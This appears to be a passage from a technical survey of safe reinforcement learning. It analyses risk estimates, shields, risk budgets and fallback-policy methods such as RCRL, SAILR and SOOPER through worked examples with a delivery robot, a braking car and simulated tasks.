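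The floor rules out the shortcut only if the penalty for each rescue exceeds 130. Between 90 and 130, the shortcut is worse than the baseline but still permitted. Updating the baseline, as Xu and colleagues do, can even count against the safe route. Once the data show that the shortcut earns 9.8, the shortcut becomes the new baseline, and every trip by the safe route then falls 1.8 short of it.

Without resets, a fall ends all later earnings, and the expected total eventually reflects this:

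| Trips, all by the shortcut | Expected total | Floor | Chance of being in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.1 | 36.0 | 10% |
| 20 | 162.9 | 144.0 | 33% |
| 33 | 238.4 | 237.6 | 49% |
| 34 | 243.5 | 244.8 | 50% |
| 50 | 311.6 | 360.0 | 64% |

The robot's expected total stays at or above the floor through trip 33, when the robot is about as likely to be in the pit as not. Switching back to the baseline on trip 34 is too late, because the robot then has only a 51% chance of being able to earn anything. Its expected total would rise by 4.1 while the floor rises by 7.2. A test that checks one trip ahead would approve all 33 trips and then leave the robot with no permissible choice.

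For the floor to hold forever, the robot has to stop taking the shortcut much sooner. If it has probability $q$ of being in the pit when it returns to the baseline for good, it earns $8(1-q)$ per trip on average, so the floor requires $q \le \alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this allows five shortcut trips over the robot's working life. A permanent floor on expected reward therefore limits the risk of permanent loss to $\alpha$, but a company may have chosen $\alpha$ based on how much revenue it could lose, without considering the loss of robots.

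CUCRL2 would not enforce even this limit. Its test counts 8 for every trip on which the robot runs the baseline policy, wherever the robot is, so the calculated margin would keep growing while the robot sat in the pit and earned nothing. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover the robot without resets because it assumes an MDP that is ergodic under every policy. Under that assumption, every policy must eventually visit every state, which rules out both pits with no exit and a baseline that always keeps the robot out of pits.

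## Estimating the risk that an action leads to an unsafe state

A floor under total reward can permit dangerous actions such as the delivery robot's shortcut, because reward measures danger only indirectly. A more direct method is to list the states the agent must not enter and, before each action, estimate its probability of leading to one of them. The agent then chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is low enough. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) based the algorithm Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL) on this method in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*.

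### Transition risk

Transition risk is the probability that taking an action and then following a given policy leads to an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The policy matters because driving towards a cliff is harmless if the driver then brakes. Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent takes one action and then acts as safely as it can, like the novice helicopter pilot in Moldovan and Abbeel's example.

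The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states. With no steps left, the risk $\rho^0(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With more steps left, an unsafe state still has a risk of 1, and every other state has

$$\rho^{n+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{n}(s'),\qquad \rho^{n+1}(s)=\min_a\,\rho^{n+1}(s,a).$$

After $m$ rounds this gives the $m$-step risk $\rho^m(s,a)$ of each action.

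Suppose an agent on a grid moves as intended 96% of the time and has a 1% chance of each of the four other outcomes (moving in one of the other three directions or staying put). If one neighbouring cell is unsafe, every action except walking into it has a one-step risk of 1%. From one row further back, a step towards the unsafe cell has a two-step risk of $0.96 \times 0.01 = 0.0096$.

For the delivery robot, one shortcut trip has a risk of 2% over any horizon, because the definition assumes that the robot takes the baseline route afterwards. The calculation therefore excludes the 64% risk of making fifty shortcut trips.

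Mitta and colleagues also assume that the agent can see which states within a certain number of steps are unsafe, and that the horizon $m$ does not exceed that number. The agent therefore knows which nearby states are unsafe and is unsure only of where its actions lead, whereas Shinde and colleagues assume the opposite.

### Chance and lack of data

The robot's 2% risk of a fall is chance, which no amount of data removes. A robot that doesn't know the figure also has epistemic uncertainty. Suppose it begins by treating every fall probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then makes 34 shortcut trips without a fall. There are several ways to turn what it now knows into one number:

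| Rule | Estimated risk per trip |
|---|---|
| Share of recorded trips that ended in a fall | 0% |
| Average over the robot's belief | 2.8% |
| Level that the risk is below with 90% probability | 6.4% |
| Highest value in a 90% confidence interval | 8.4% |
| Average over the worst 10% of the robot's belief | 9.0% |

With a risk limit of 5%, the first two rules allow the shortcut and the other three forbid it. If a fleet had recorded 10,000 trips with 200 falls, all five estimates would lie between 2.0% and 2.3%, and all five rules would allow the shortcut. As data accumulate, the estimates need less allowance for uncertainty, but the actual risk of falling into the pit does not change.

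The third rule is an upper confidence bound on risk, which makes it pessimistic, whereas the upper confidence bounds used in bandit algorithms are optimistic because they are on reward.

The last rule is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $q$ of a distribution. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use an equivalent definition for a loss $L$ with distribution $P$:

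$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(L)=\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\quad\text{such that } Q(x)\le P(x)/q \text{ for every outcome } x .$$

The risk estimate is the average outcome after an imagined adversary makes bad outcomes more likely, with no outcome becoming more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. At $q=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes the worst case.

The tail average can be taken over models, as in the table, or over outcomes under one model. A robot that knows the 2% risk can calculate that the worst 10% of its shortcut trips earn 8 on average, the same as the baseline, and the worst 5% earn 6. If it judges routes by their worst 5%, it will stay on the baseline. But if it relies only on its 34 clean trips, which all earned 10, the tail average over outcomes is also 10 and gives no protection.

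Löhr and colleagues show this failure in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, but still earns more on average than a safe detour. The agent plans from a fixed dataset that contains $k$ observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that applied CVaR to the observed crash frequencies drove into the hazard whenever the data contained no crash. A second agent applied CVaR to the highest crash probability in a set of plausible ones. The set contains every probability whose likelihood is at least $\alpha$ times the maximum likelihood. After $k$ observations without a crash, the highest probability in the set is $1-\alpha^{1/k}$, which is 26% for $k=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$. This agent never crashed at any $k$. It would also avoid a harmless cell until it had enough data on it, and in this task it cannot collect more data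 itself.

### Planning with pessimistic models

A planner can build pessimism into the transition model instead of estimating the risk of single actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a distributionally robust MDP as one in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a set around a nominal model. The planner seeks the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. To account for transition risk, it replaces the sum in the recursion with its largest value over the set. Wendl and colleagues take a similarly pessimistic view of expected cost to decide when a baseline policy should take over.

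In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) start from a distribution over transition models and, at every step, give more weight to the models that lead to lower reward or higher cost. This avoids the search for a worst case. They prove it is equivalent to solving a distributionally robust problem in which an opponent may reweight the models within limits.

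The algorithm needs data from only one training environment. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, it generates five altered versions, in which each component of the change in state is up to 20% larger or smaller. It sorts the five by estimated cost. With the weighting used in the main experiments, the worst version counts for about 46% of the estimate and the best for about 6%. The algorithm ranks the versions separately for reward and weights them in the same way.

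Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated balancing and walking tasks and tested them in environments with altered physics.

| Method | Tests within the cost budget | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 |
| Plain average over models | 74% | 0.67 |
| Risk-averse weighting | 80% | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 0.48 |

Most of the gain comes from considering several models, and risk aversion adds a smaller amount. The adversarial method did slightly better, but it deliberately takes harmful actions during training. The guarantee covers only alterations included in the user's chosen distribution, and a fifth of the tests still exceeded the budget. Queeney and Benosman also treat the gap between training and deployment as irreducible, unlike a learner's uncertainty, so their agent doesn't become less cautious with experience.

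### Risk-aware Cautious RL

RCRL keeps a separate belief for each action in each state. The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $s_j$, and the parameters behave like counts. Whenever the action leads to $s_j$, the agent adds 1 to $\alpha_j$. The counts it starts with are its prior. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the counts, the belief about the probability $p_j$ has

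$$\mathbb{E}[p_j]=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_j]=\frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)} .$$

Counts of 12 and 4 imply the same mean as 1,200 and 400, but a much larger variance. (In continuous spaces, other researchers use Gaussian processes instead of counts.)

Before each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs the backward recursion with the mean probabilities, which gives an approximate mean risk $\bar\rho$ for each available action.
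2. It approximates the variance $\bar V$ of that risk.
3. It combines the two into an upper bound $\Phi$.
4. It allows every action with $\Phi\le\Phi_{\max}$, where the user sets $\Phi_{\max}$. If no action qualifies, it allows only those with the lowest mean risk.
5. A second learner picks among the allowed actions, favouring those with higher estimated reward.

The second learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience without a transition model.

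For step 2, Mitta and colleagues treat the $m$-step risk as a function $g$ of all the transition probabilities and approximate it by a straight line around their means. This gives

$$\bar V=\sum_{(s,b)}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_j}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_j,p_k),$$

where the outer sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action, and $p_j$ and $p_k$ are transition probabilities for that pair. The derivatives measure how strongly the risk depends on each probability, so doubt about a transition that cannot lead to danger adds nothing.

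Step 3 uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any random quantity with a known mean and variance. With confidence $C$, the risk is at most

$$\Phi=\bar\rho+\sqrt{\bar V\,\frac{C}{1-C}} .$$

At 90% confidence, the square root equals three standard deviations. The table applies the formula to an action with five possible outcomes, one of which is unsafe and has a starting count of 1.

| Starting counts | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Bound at 90% |
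|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.69 |
| 12, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0625 | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The inequality is loose because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The exact 90% levels for these beliefs are 0.44, 0.14 and 0.023, so over a single step the bound overstates them by more than half.

The required confidence starts below 1 and falls towards zero as the agent visits a state more often, so the margin disappears and only the mean risk has to stay below the limit. Mitta and colleagues lower the confidence because finding a good policy may require the agent to try actions it is less sure of.

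### A slippery bridge

The main experiment uses a 20 by 20 grid with the slipping probabilities given earlier. The agent must cross a narrow bridge between unsafe cells, which takes at least 22 steps. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe cell or has taken 400 steps. The agent sees two steps ahead and uses a horizon of two. The three priors are those in the table above, and the counts of 96 and 1 match the true probabilities exactly. Results are averages over ten agents with five actions each.

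| Prior | Risk limit | Crossings | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative (all counts 1) | 0.33 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| Uninformative (all counts 1) | 0.01 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| Weak (12 and 1) | 0.33 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 500 |
| Weak (12 and 1) | 0.01 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate (96 and 1) | 0.01 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
| Accurate (96 and 1) | 0.0033 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |
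| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 414.6 | 990.5 | 1,500 |

Q-learning entered an unsafe cell in two thirds of its episodes and found a near-optimal route in only about half its runs. All the cautious agents except the uninformed one with the strict limit found such a route within about 300 episodes. Caution made learning faster here because entering an unsafe cell ends the episode, so an agent that keeps doing so near the start rarely reaches the far side.

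At the same 1% limit, the agent with the accurate prior failed far more often than the one with the weak prior. Under the accurate prior, the two-step risk of moving next to an unsafe cell is 0.0096, just under the limit, so the agent may go there once the confidence margin has shrunk. Under the weak prior, the risk is $0.75\times0.0625=0.047$, which is too high to allow the move. Maps of the agents' visits fit this explanation: the agent with the accurate prior regularly walked through a cell next to an unsafe one, while the other took a route one column further away. The weak prior therefore protected the agent by overstating the danger more than sixfold. Because the agent kept away from the edge, it collected no data there that could correct the error.

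An accurate prior with a stricter limit is a sounder way to get the same protection. With a limit of 0.33%, the agent with the accurate prior failed 1.1 times in 500 episodes and crossed 421.3 times, compared with 384.6 crossings for the weak prior at 1%. The weak prior's good results were also lucky, and they didn't last when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves. With nine actions and a 1% limit, the agent with the weak prior crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and still failed 14.5 times.

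The uninformed agent with the 1% limit got stuck. When it first sees an unsafe cell nearby, it estimates that every action is far above the limit, so it falls back on the action with the lowest mean risk. All the actions are tied, so it picks one at random. Suppose it stays where it is and nothing happens. The estimated one-step risk of staying drops from 1/5 to 1/6, while the other actions remain at 1/5. Staying now has the lowest estimate, and each uneventful repetition lowers it further. The other estimates stay high because the agent never tries those actions. In one run, an agent visited a single cell far more often than any other because it had chosen to stay there the first time.

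Mitta and colleagues describe the fallback as a safety mode that lasts until the agent returns to a state with sufficiently safe actions, but nothing in the rule makes the agent return. The stuck agent stood beside an unsafe cell in safety mode until it slipped.

In a second experiment, the agent played Pacman in a small maze with one ghost, which moved towards the agent 90% of the time. The prior was uninformative and the risk limit was 0.33. Each run stopped once the agent had won more than 75% of its episodes. With a horizon of two steps, the agent needed 311 episodes and failed in 77 of them. With a horizon of three, it needed 275 and failed in 68. Q-learning lost all 1,500 of its episodes. The stopping rule fixes the failure rate at about a quarter in both cautious runs, so the agent with the longer horizon only reached that rate sooner. With one agent per setting, the difference may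 be luck. Mitta and colleagues add that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so it may have acted only as a stricter risk limit.

### Learning about actions the agent avoids

Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk and that the error, divided by the estimated standard deviation $\sqrt{\bar V}$, approaches a standard normal distribution. In the long run, the agent can therefore correctly judge how large its error is likely to be. The theorem requires the agent to take every available action in every reachable state infinitely often. This is a standard assumption for Q-learning, but RCRL is designed to stop the agent from taking some of those actions. An agent that met the assumption on the bridge would walk into the unsafe cells infinitely often, and without resets it would collect no more data after the first fall. The theorem therefore does not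 apply to the actions that matter most for safety, and the agent's estimates for those actions stay close to its prior.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) used a shield similar to the one that Galesloot and colleagues built for fixed logs, but recomputed it as the agent gathered data. They met the same problem. A pessimistic shield blocks unfamiliar actions as well as those known to be risky, so it can prevent the exploration that would correct its estimates. In one simulated task, in which an aircraft must avoid another, pessimistic estimates led to less safe policies than optimistic ones did. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route whose risk it knew well, and the shield then kept it there because the alternatives had higher estimated risk.

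Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take actions that the shield would otherwise block on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. In two of their five environments, agents without this exception missed better routes.

Other researchers relax the pessimism over time. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to Dirichlet beliefs over transitions. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a quantile instead. Early in learning, its agent pessimistically values an action at a low quantile of its belief. The agent moves to higher quantiles as data accumulate, especially for actions it has rarely tried. Song, Wang and Zhou object to an earlier risk-averse algorithm because its bonus for untried actions was largest at the start, when caution mattered most.

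Song and colleagues prove that their agent's regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, but they distinguish their work from safe exploration. Their agent is meant to be cautious only temporarily, to guard against bad estimates. If the delivery robot followed a schedule that grew more optimistic about rarely tried actions, it would eventually favour the shortcut because it had avoided that route.

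RCRL has a version of this problem too, because the confidence it requires falls as the agent visits a state more often, regardless of which actions the agent took there. After a thousand uneventful visits, the agent judges an action it has never tried there solely by the mean of that action's prior.

### Errors in the bound

Cantelli's inequality is exact, but the mean and variance that RCRL puts into it are guaranteed to be correct only for a single step. Over several steps, the risk involves products of uncertain probabilities, and the linear approximation leaves out part of the variance. Suppose an agent enters an unsafe state only if two separate transitions both go wrong, and all its counts are 1. The mean risk is 0.04. The approximate standard deviation is 0.046 and the true one is 0.053, so the 90% bound is 0.18 instead of 0.20. The inequality is probably loose enough to make up for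 a gap of this size, but Mitta and colleagues do not prove that it always is. The mean can also be wrong if the agent may repeat an action in the same state within the horizon, for the same reason that the average model was wrong about the ledge.

A bigger problem is that the confidence describes the agent's belief, not how often the bound holds in the world. If a designer sets the starting counts to 9,999 safe outcomes and 1 fall, the robot is over 90% confident that the shortcut's risk is below 0.05%, and the bound is valid for that belief even though the true risk is 2%. Experience elsewhere would help with the pooled counts of Engelen and colleagues, but it doesn't help here because the beliefs are independent.

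### Dangers beyond the horizon

An agent with a horizon of two steps assigns no risk to a danger three steps away. This does little harm if the agent can stop or turn round at any moment, as on the bridge. But a car with the same horizon that needs five steps to brake would detect a wall too late to avoid it.

Brorholt and colleagues designed an environment to test deferred danger. The agent chooses between two roads at the start and must follow its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but may lead to an unsafe state on the way. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the agent chose the higher-reward road, and 40.1% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it chose the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

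In another of their environments, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Here a longer horizon lowered the risk gradually, at a cost in reward:

| Horizon (steps) | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Transition risk covers only the states that the user lists as unsafe, so a longer horizon does not help detect a danger missing from the list. If the user lists only crashes, a crater with no exit has zero transition risk, even though an agent inside it cannot get home. Low transition risk means only that the agent can probably avoid the listed states for $m$ more steps.

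### A budget for the whole run

The risk limit in RCRL applies to each decision separately. If each of the 22 steps across the bridge carried a 1% risk, the agent would fail on about 20% of its crossings without exceeding a 1% limit. The agent with the accurate prior failed in only 2.9% of episodes because most of its steps were far from the edge. With a limit of 2% or more and an accurate estimate, the delivery robot may take the shortcut every time, as it may under repeated δ-safe plans.

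Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a violation budget. The agent starts with a total allowed risk $p$, and before each action it divides what is left among the possible next states. If $y$ is the current budget and $v(s')$ is the share that the agent would carry into state $s'$, the shield allows action $a$ only if

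$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y ,$$

where the maximum is over all plausible transition probabilities. An unsafe state needs a share of 1. Every other state needs at least the worst-case risk that remains there even if the agent acts as safely as possible. By induction, the total risk never exceeds $p$.

Suppose the delivery robot knows the 2% risk of falling on the shortcut and starts with a risk budget of 0.05. The first shortcut trip uses 0.02, which leaves $0.03/0.98\approx0.031$ if the robot arrives. After a second successful trip it has 0.011 left, too little for a third. It could still choose the shortcut at random with probability 54%, which would use up the budget exactly. After that, it has to use the baseline route.

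The robot has to divide its budget in advance because a shield can use only the outcomes that occur, while a policy's overall safety also depends on what it would have done after other outcomes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concludes that a shield cannot combine the strongest guarantee of safety with the strongest guarantee of not restricting safe policies. The paper tracks incurred risk, the risk that the agent's choices so far have added compared with the safest policy, and offers two compromises. An optimistic shield lets the agent act freely until the risk passes a threshold. A pessimistic shield restricts the agent until it has built up a large enough safety margin.

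Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level when they had few samples. The robust shields met it, though they earned less reward until they had more data, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes per configuration, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to detect a small shortfall.

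The method also relies on a simulator that supplies between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The delivery robot therefore has to fall into the pit many times in simulation before its first real trip.

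## Switching to a baseline policy when danger is predicted

Some methods hand over control entirely rather than blocking single actions as a shield does. An exploring policy acts until a test fails, and then an already trusted fallback policy takes over. This prevents harm only if the fallback can still succeed when it takes control.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s. Its fallback is to brake, which on a wet road slows it by 5 m/s every second. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, here 40 m. The agent first runs its test 95 m from the wall and repeats it every half second, or every 10 m at this speed.

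| The car drives on as long as | It starts braking at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the next half second brings no crash | 5 m | hits the wall at 18.7 m/s |
| braking now would stop it in time | 35 m | hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
| braking half a second later would stop it in time | 45 m | stops 5 m short |

The second rule fails because it checks the fallback only from the car's current position. At 45 m the car can still stop, so it drives on, and at 35 m it is too late. Before each action, the agent has to check whether the fallback would still succeed afterwards.

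If the agent does not know how well the brakes work, it has to switch earlier. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop, so it must brake as soon as it is less than 110 m from the wall. If the road turns out to be only wet, the car stops about 70 m short of the wall. Each stop provides data on the road's grip, which lets the agent switch a little later the next time.

Some methods assume the timing problem does not arise. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm for relying on an emergency stop that works instantly in any state.

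### Backup policies for a gas turbine and a helicopter

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a safety function, which estimates how safe a state is, and a backup policy, which leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. They tested the design on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. Their backup policy has to return the turbine to a safe state from which it can go on exploring, whereas the brakes in the example above keep the car out of danger but may leave it stuck.

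García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, switched to a baseline policy when the agent reached an unfamiliar state. Their algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), starts from a baseline that does the task safely but far from optimally. The agent stores cases, each containing a state, an action and the state's estimated value. If a new state lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one, it counts as known, and the agent takes the action from the nearest case. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states under the baseline.

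In the first phase of PI-SRL, the agent learns to copy the baseline. The copy acts in known states, and the baseline takes over in unknown ones, where the agent stores the baseline's action as a new case. In a simulated helicopter task, a copy built this way, with a limit of 49,735 cases, hovered without crashing. It averaged −85,130 points per episode, compared with −78,036 for the baseline. A copy built only by recording the baseline's actions still crashed continually after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases, because small copying errors added up and took the helicopter into states that the recordings did not cover.

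In the second phase, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored actions. If the noise takes it into an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known one. The agent learns only from episodes that score within 5% of the best one so far. In those episodes, it replaces a stored action if the noisy version did better than expected. It also adds to its memory the unknown states it passed through, so the known region can grow or move.

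Twelve numbers describe the helicopter's state, and the agent sets four controls. Each episode lasts up to 6,000 steps, in changing wind. García and Fernández averaged ten runs of 5,000 episodes for each setting:

| Method | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.0009 | −36,020 | none |
| PI-SRL, σ = 0.009 | −15,140 | few |
| Evolutionary method | −14,260 | significantly more |

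The evolutionary method had won the helicopter event of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition. With the smaller amount of noise, PI-SRL cut the baseline's losses by more than half without crashing. Most of the remaining improvement required enough noise to crash the helicopter occasionally, and noise above 0.009 caused more crashes without raising the reward.

### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

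García and Fernández assume that nearby states have similar optimal actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. They also count only safe actions as optimal. Together, these imply that an action that is safe in one state is roughly safe in nearby states. This is false near the limit of what a fallback can do. A car 40 m from the wall on the wet road can barely stop in time from 20 m/s. From 21 m/s it needs 44.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 6.4 m/s.

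PI-SRL switches to the baseline policy only once the agent has entered an unknown state, so it needs a margin between the known region and the danger. The helicopter had such a margin from the start. The highest rewards were for hovering at the target position, far from the speeds and angles that count as a crash, so learning also moved the known region away from danger. Learning had the same effect when the agent balanced a pole on a cart. One pair of high-noise runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000.

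In a parking task, the shortest route to the garage passed close to an obstacle, so pursuing higher reward led the car towards danger. At the noise level with the highest reward, the car collided in about 79 of 500 trials and received roughly 29% more reward than the baseline would have. García and Fernández acknowledge that the algorithm often enters error states while exploring if they border the known region. They suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error.

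The takeover also fails if the environment becomes less predictable. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance of the car's steering after the copying phase, the car kept colliding even with $\sigma = 0$. They assume that the baseline can guide the agent back to known states, but PI-SRL never checks whether the baseline can do this from the state where it takes over.

### Comparing each action with the fallback

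Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced SAILR, an algorithm that checks each action before the agent takes it. Let $\mu$ be the fallback policy. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\mu$, and let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be the risk if the fallback acts immediately. The fallback takes over if

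$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta .$$

At 45 m from the wall, driving on makes a crash certain and braking avoids it. The difference in crash probability is 1, so the car brakes in time.

As with the risk limit in RCRL, the threshold $\eta$ applies to each action separately, so the added risks accumulate. Even with exact estimates, they can add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this equals 1, which allows any level of risk.

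Wagener and colleagues discount future risk in the same way as future reward, so a policy that leads to a late crash can still count as safe, as it can under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of δ-safety.

SAILR trains the exploring policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in a modified MDP. Whenever the fallback would take over, the modified MDP moves the agent to a final state with a reward of −1. The agent thus learns to avoid actions that trigger the fallback, and the finished policy runs without it. If training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one for the modified MDP, its risk from the start state exceeds that of the fallback by at most $\varepsilon$. Its reward $V^{\hat\pi}$ satisfies

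$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the fallback would ever interrupt the best policy $\pi^*$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so for $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible total is 100. If the fallback would interrupt the best policy in 10% of runs, the bound allows a loss of 20 plus $\varepsilon$. At 50% or more it guarantees nothing.

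The result makes few assumptions about the environment. Unsafe states must give no reward, and the agent must be unable to leave them. The fallback policy has to be safe only from the start state. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard constrained methods. Wendl and colleagues object that Wagener and colleagues give no conditions under which the interruptions would eventually stop, and that Wagener and colleagues' guarantee allows arbitrarily poor rewards during training.

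### The switching test in SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues designed Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL (SOOPER) to address both objections. They call the fallback a policy prior because it represents prior knowledge of both the task and the danger. They train it in advance, in a simulator or on logged data, to keep its cost low even if the model is wrong. For most simulated tasks, they varied the physics during training and added a cost wherever the next state differed between variants. With logged data, they penalised both reward and cost wherever the learned model was uncertain.

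During each episode, the agent keeps a running total $c_{<t}$ of its discounted cost. It may take the exploring policy's next action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d ,$$

where $d$ is the budget and $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the test fails, the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

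Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. Its best model predicts a cost of 3 for taking an action and then following the fallback, and the allowance for uncertainty is 4. The total is 11, so the fallback takes over. Once more data have reduced the allowance to 2, the total is 9 and the agent may take the action. The agent can therefore explore further as its model improves, without any change to the fallback.

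To find the allowance exactly, the agent would have to search all plausible models for the worst one. SOOPER instead uses the best model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, much as Moldovan and Abbeel did for the chance of return. The penalty is the epistemic uncertainty at that step multiplied by

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_{\mathcal S}})\,\beta}{\sigma} .$$

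Here $\bar C$ is a bound on the cost per step, $d_{\mathcal S}$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence margin, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. For $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\bar C = \beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the multiplier is 2,970, so the model must be very accurate before the agent may leave the fallback.

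In practice, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting and estimate the uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, increasing $\lambda$ kept the agent within budget more reliably but reduced its reward.

### Planning up to the switch

The agent trains its exploring policy in simulated runs of its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A run ends as soon as the test would fail, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point on.

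This final reward can change which plan the agent prefers. Suppose one plan earns 5 before the switch and the fallback would earn another 3, while a second plan earns 7 without triggering the fallback. Without discounting, the first plan is worth 8 under SOOPER, so the agent prefers it. Under SAILR it would be worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent would prefer the second plan. Ending the simulated runs at the switch is also necessary. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature in two tasks, costs stayed high because the agent could not learn from the simulated runs that its plan would trigger the fallback. With the feature, the agent used the fallback less and less as training went on.

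SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. One part of the bonus encourages the agent to look for higher rewards. The other encourages it to collect data that make the cost estimates less pessimistic, even where it expects little reward, because those data may allow it to take better routes elsewhere. An earlier algorithm, ActSafe, first explores without regard to reward, so it may receive very little during that phase.

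### The safety theorem and the role of chance

The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within $d$. It rests on several assumptions:

- The environment's noise is Gaussian. (Wendl and colleagues note that some other distributions would also work.)
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, and the dynamics are regular enough for the agent to learn them from limited data.
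- The set of plausible models always contains the true dynamics.
- The fallback meets the budget from the start states under every model that is plausible before learning begins.

The proof proceeds step by step. The last assumption ensures that the agent can switch safely at the start. The test for each action then counts the worst-case cost of switching immediately afterwards, so if one action passes and the next fails, the fallback takes over from a state that the previous test took into account. This rule stopped the car 5 m short of the wall.

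The argument works if actions have predictable results, but it can fail when chance is involved, because the running total includes costs that have occurred but not risks that the agent has taken and survived. Suppose an episode consists of many trips by the delivery robot, a fall costs 1, and the budget is 0.05. The robot's model correctly gives the shortcut a 2% risk of a fall. Before the first trip, the running total is 0. Taking the shortcut once and then following the baseline has an expected cost of about 0.02, so the trip passes the test. If the robot arrives safely, the total is still 0 and the next trip passes too. The robot therefore takes the shortcut every time until it falls. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, the expected cost of the episode is about 0.66, thirteen times the budget.

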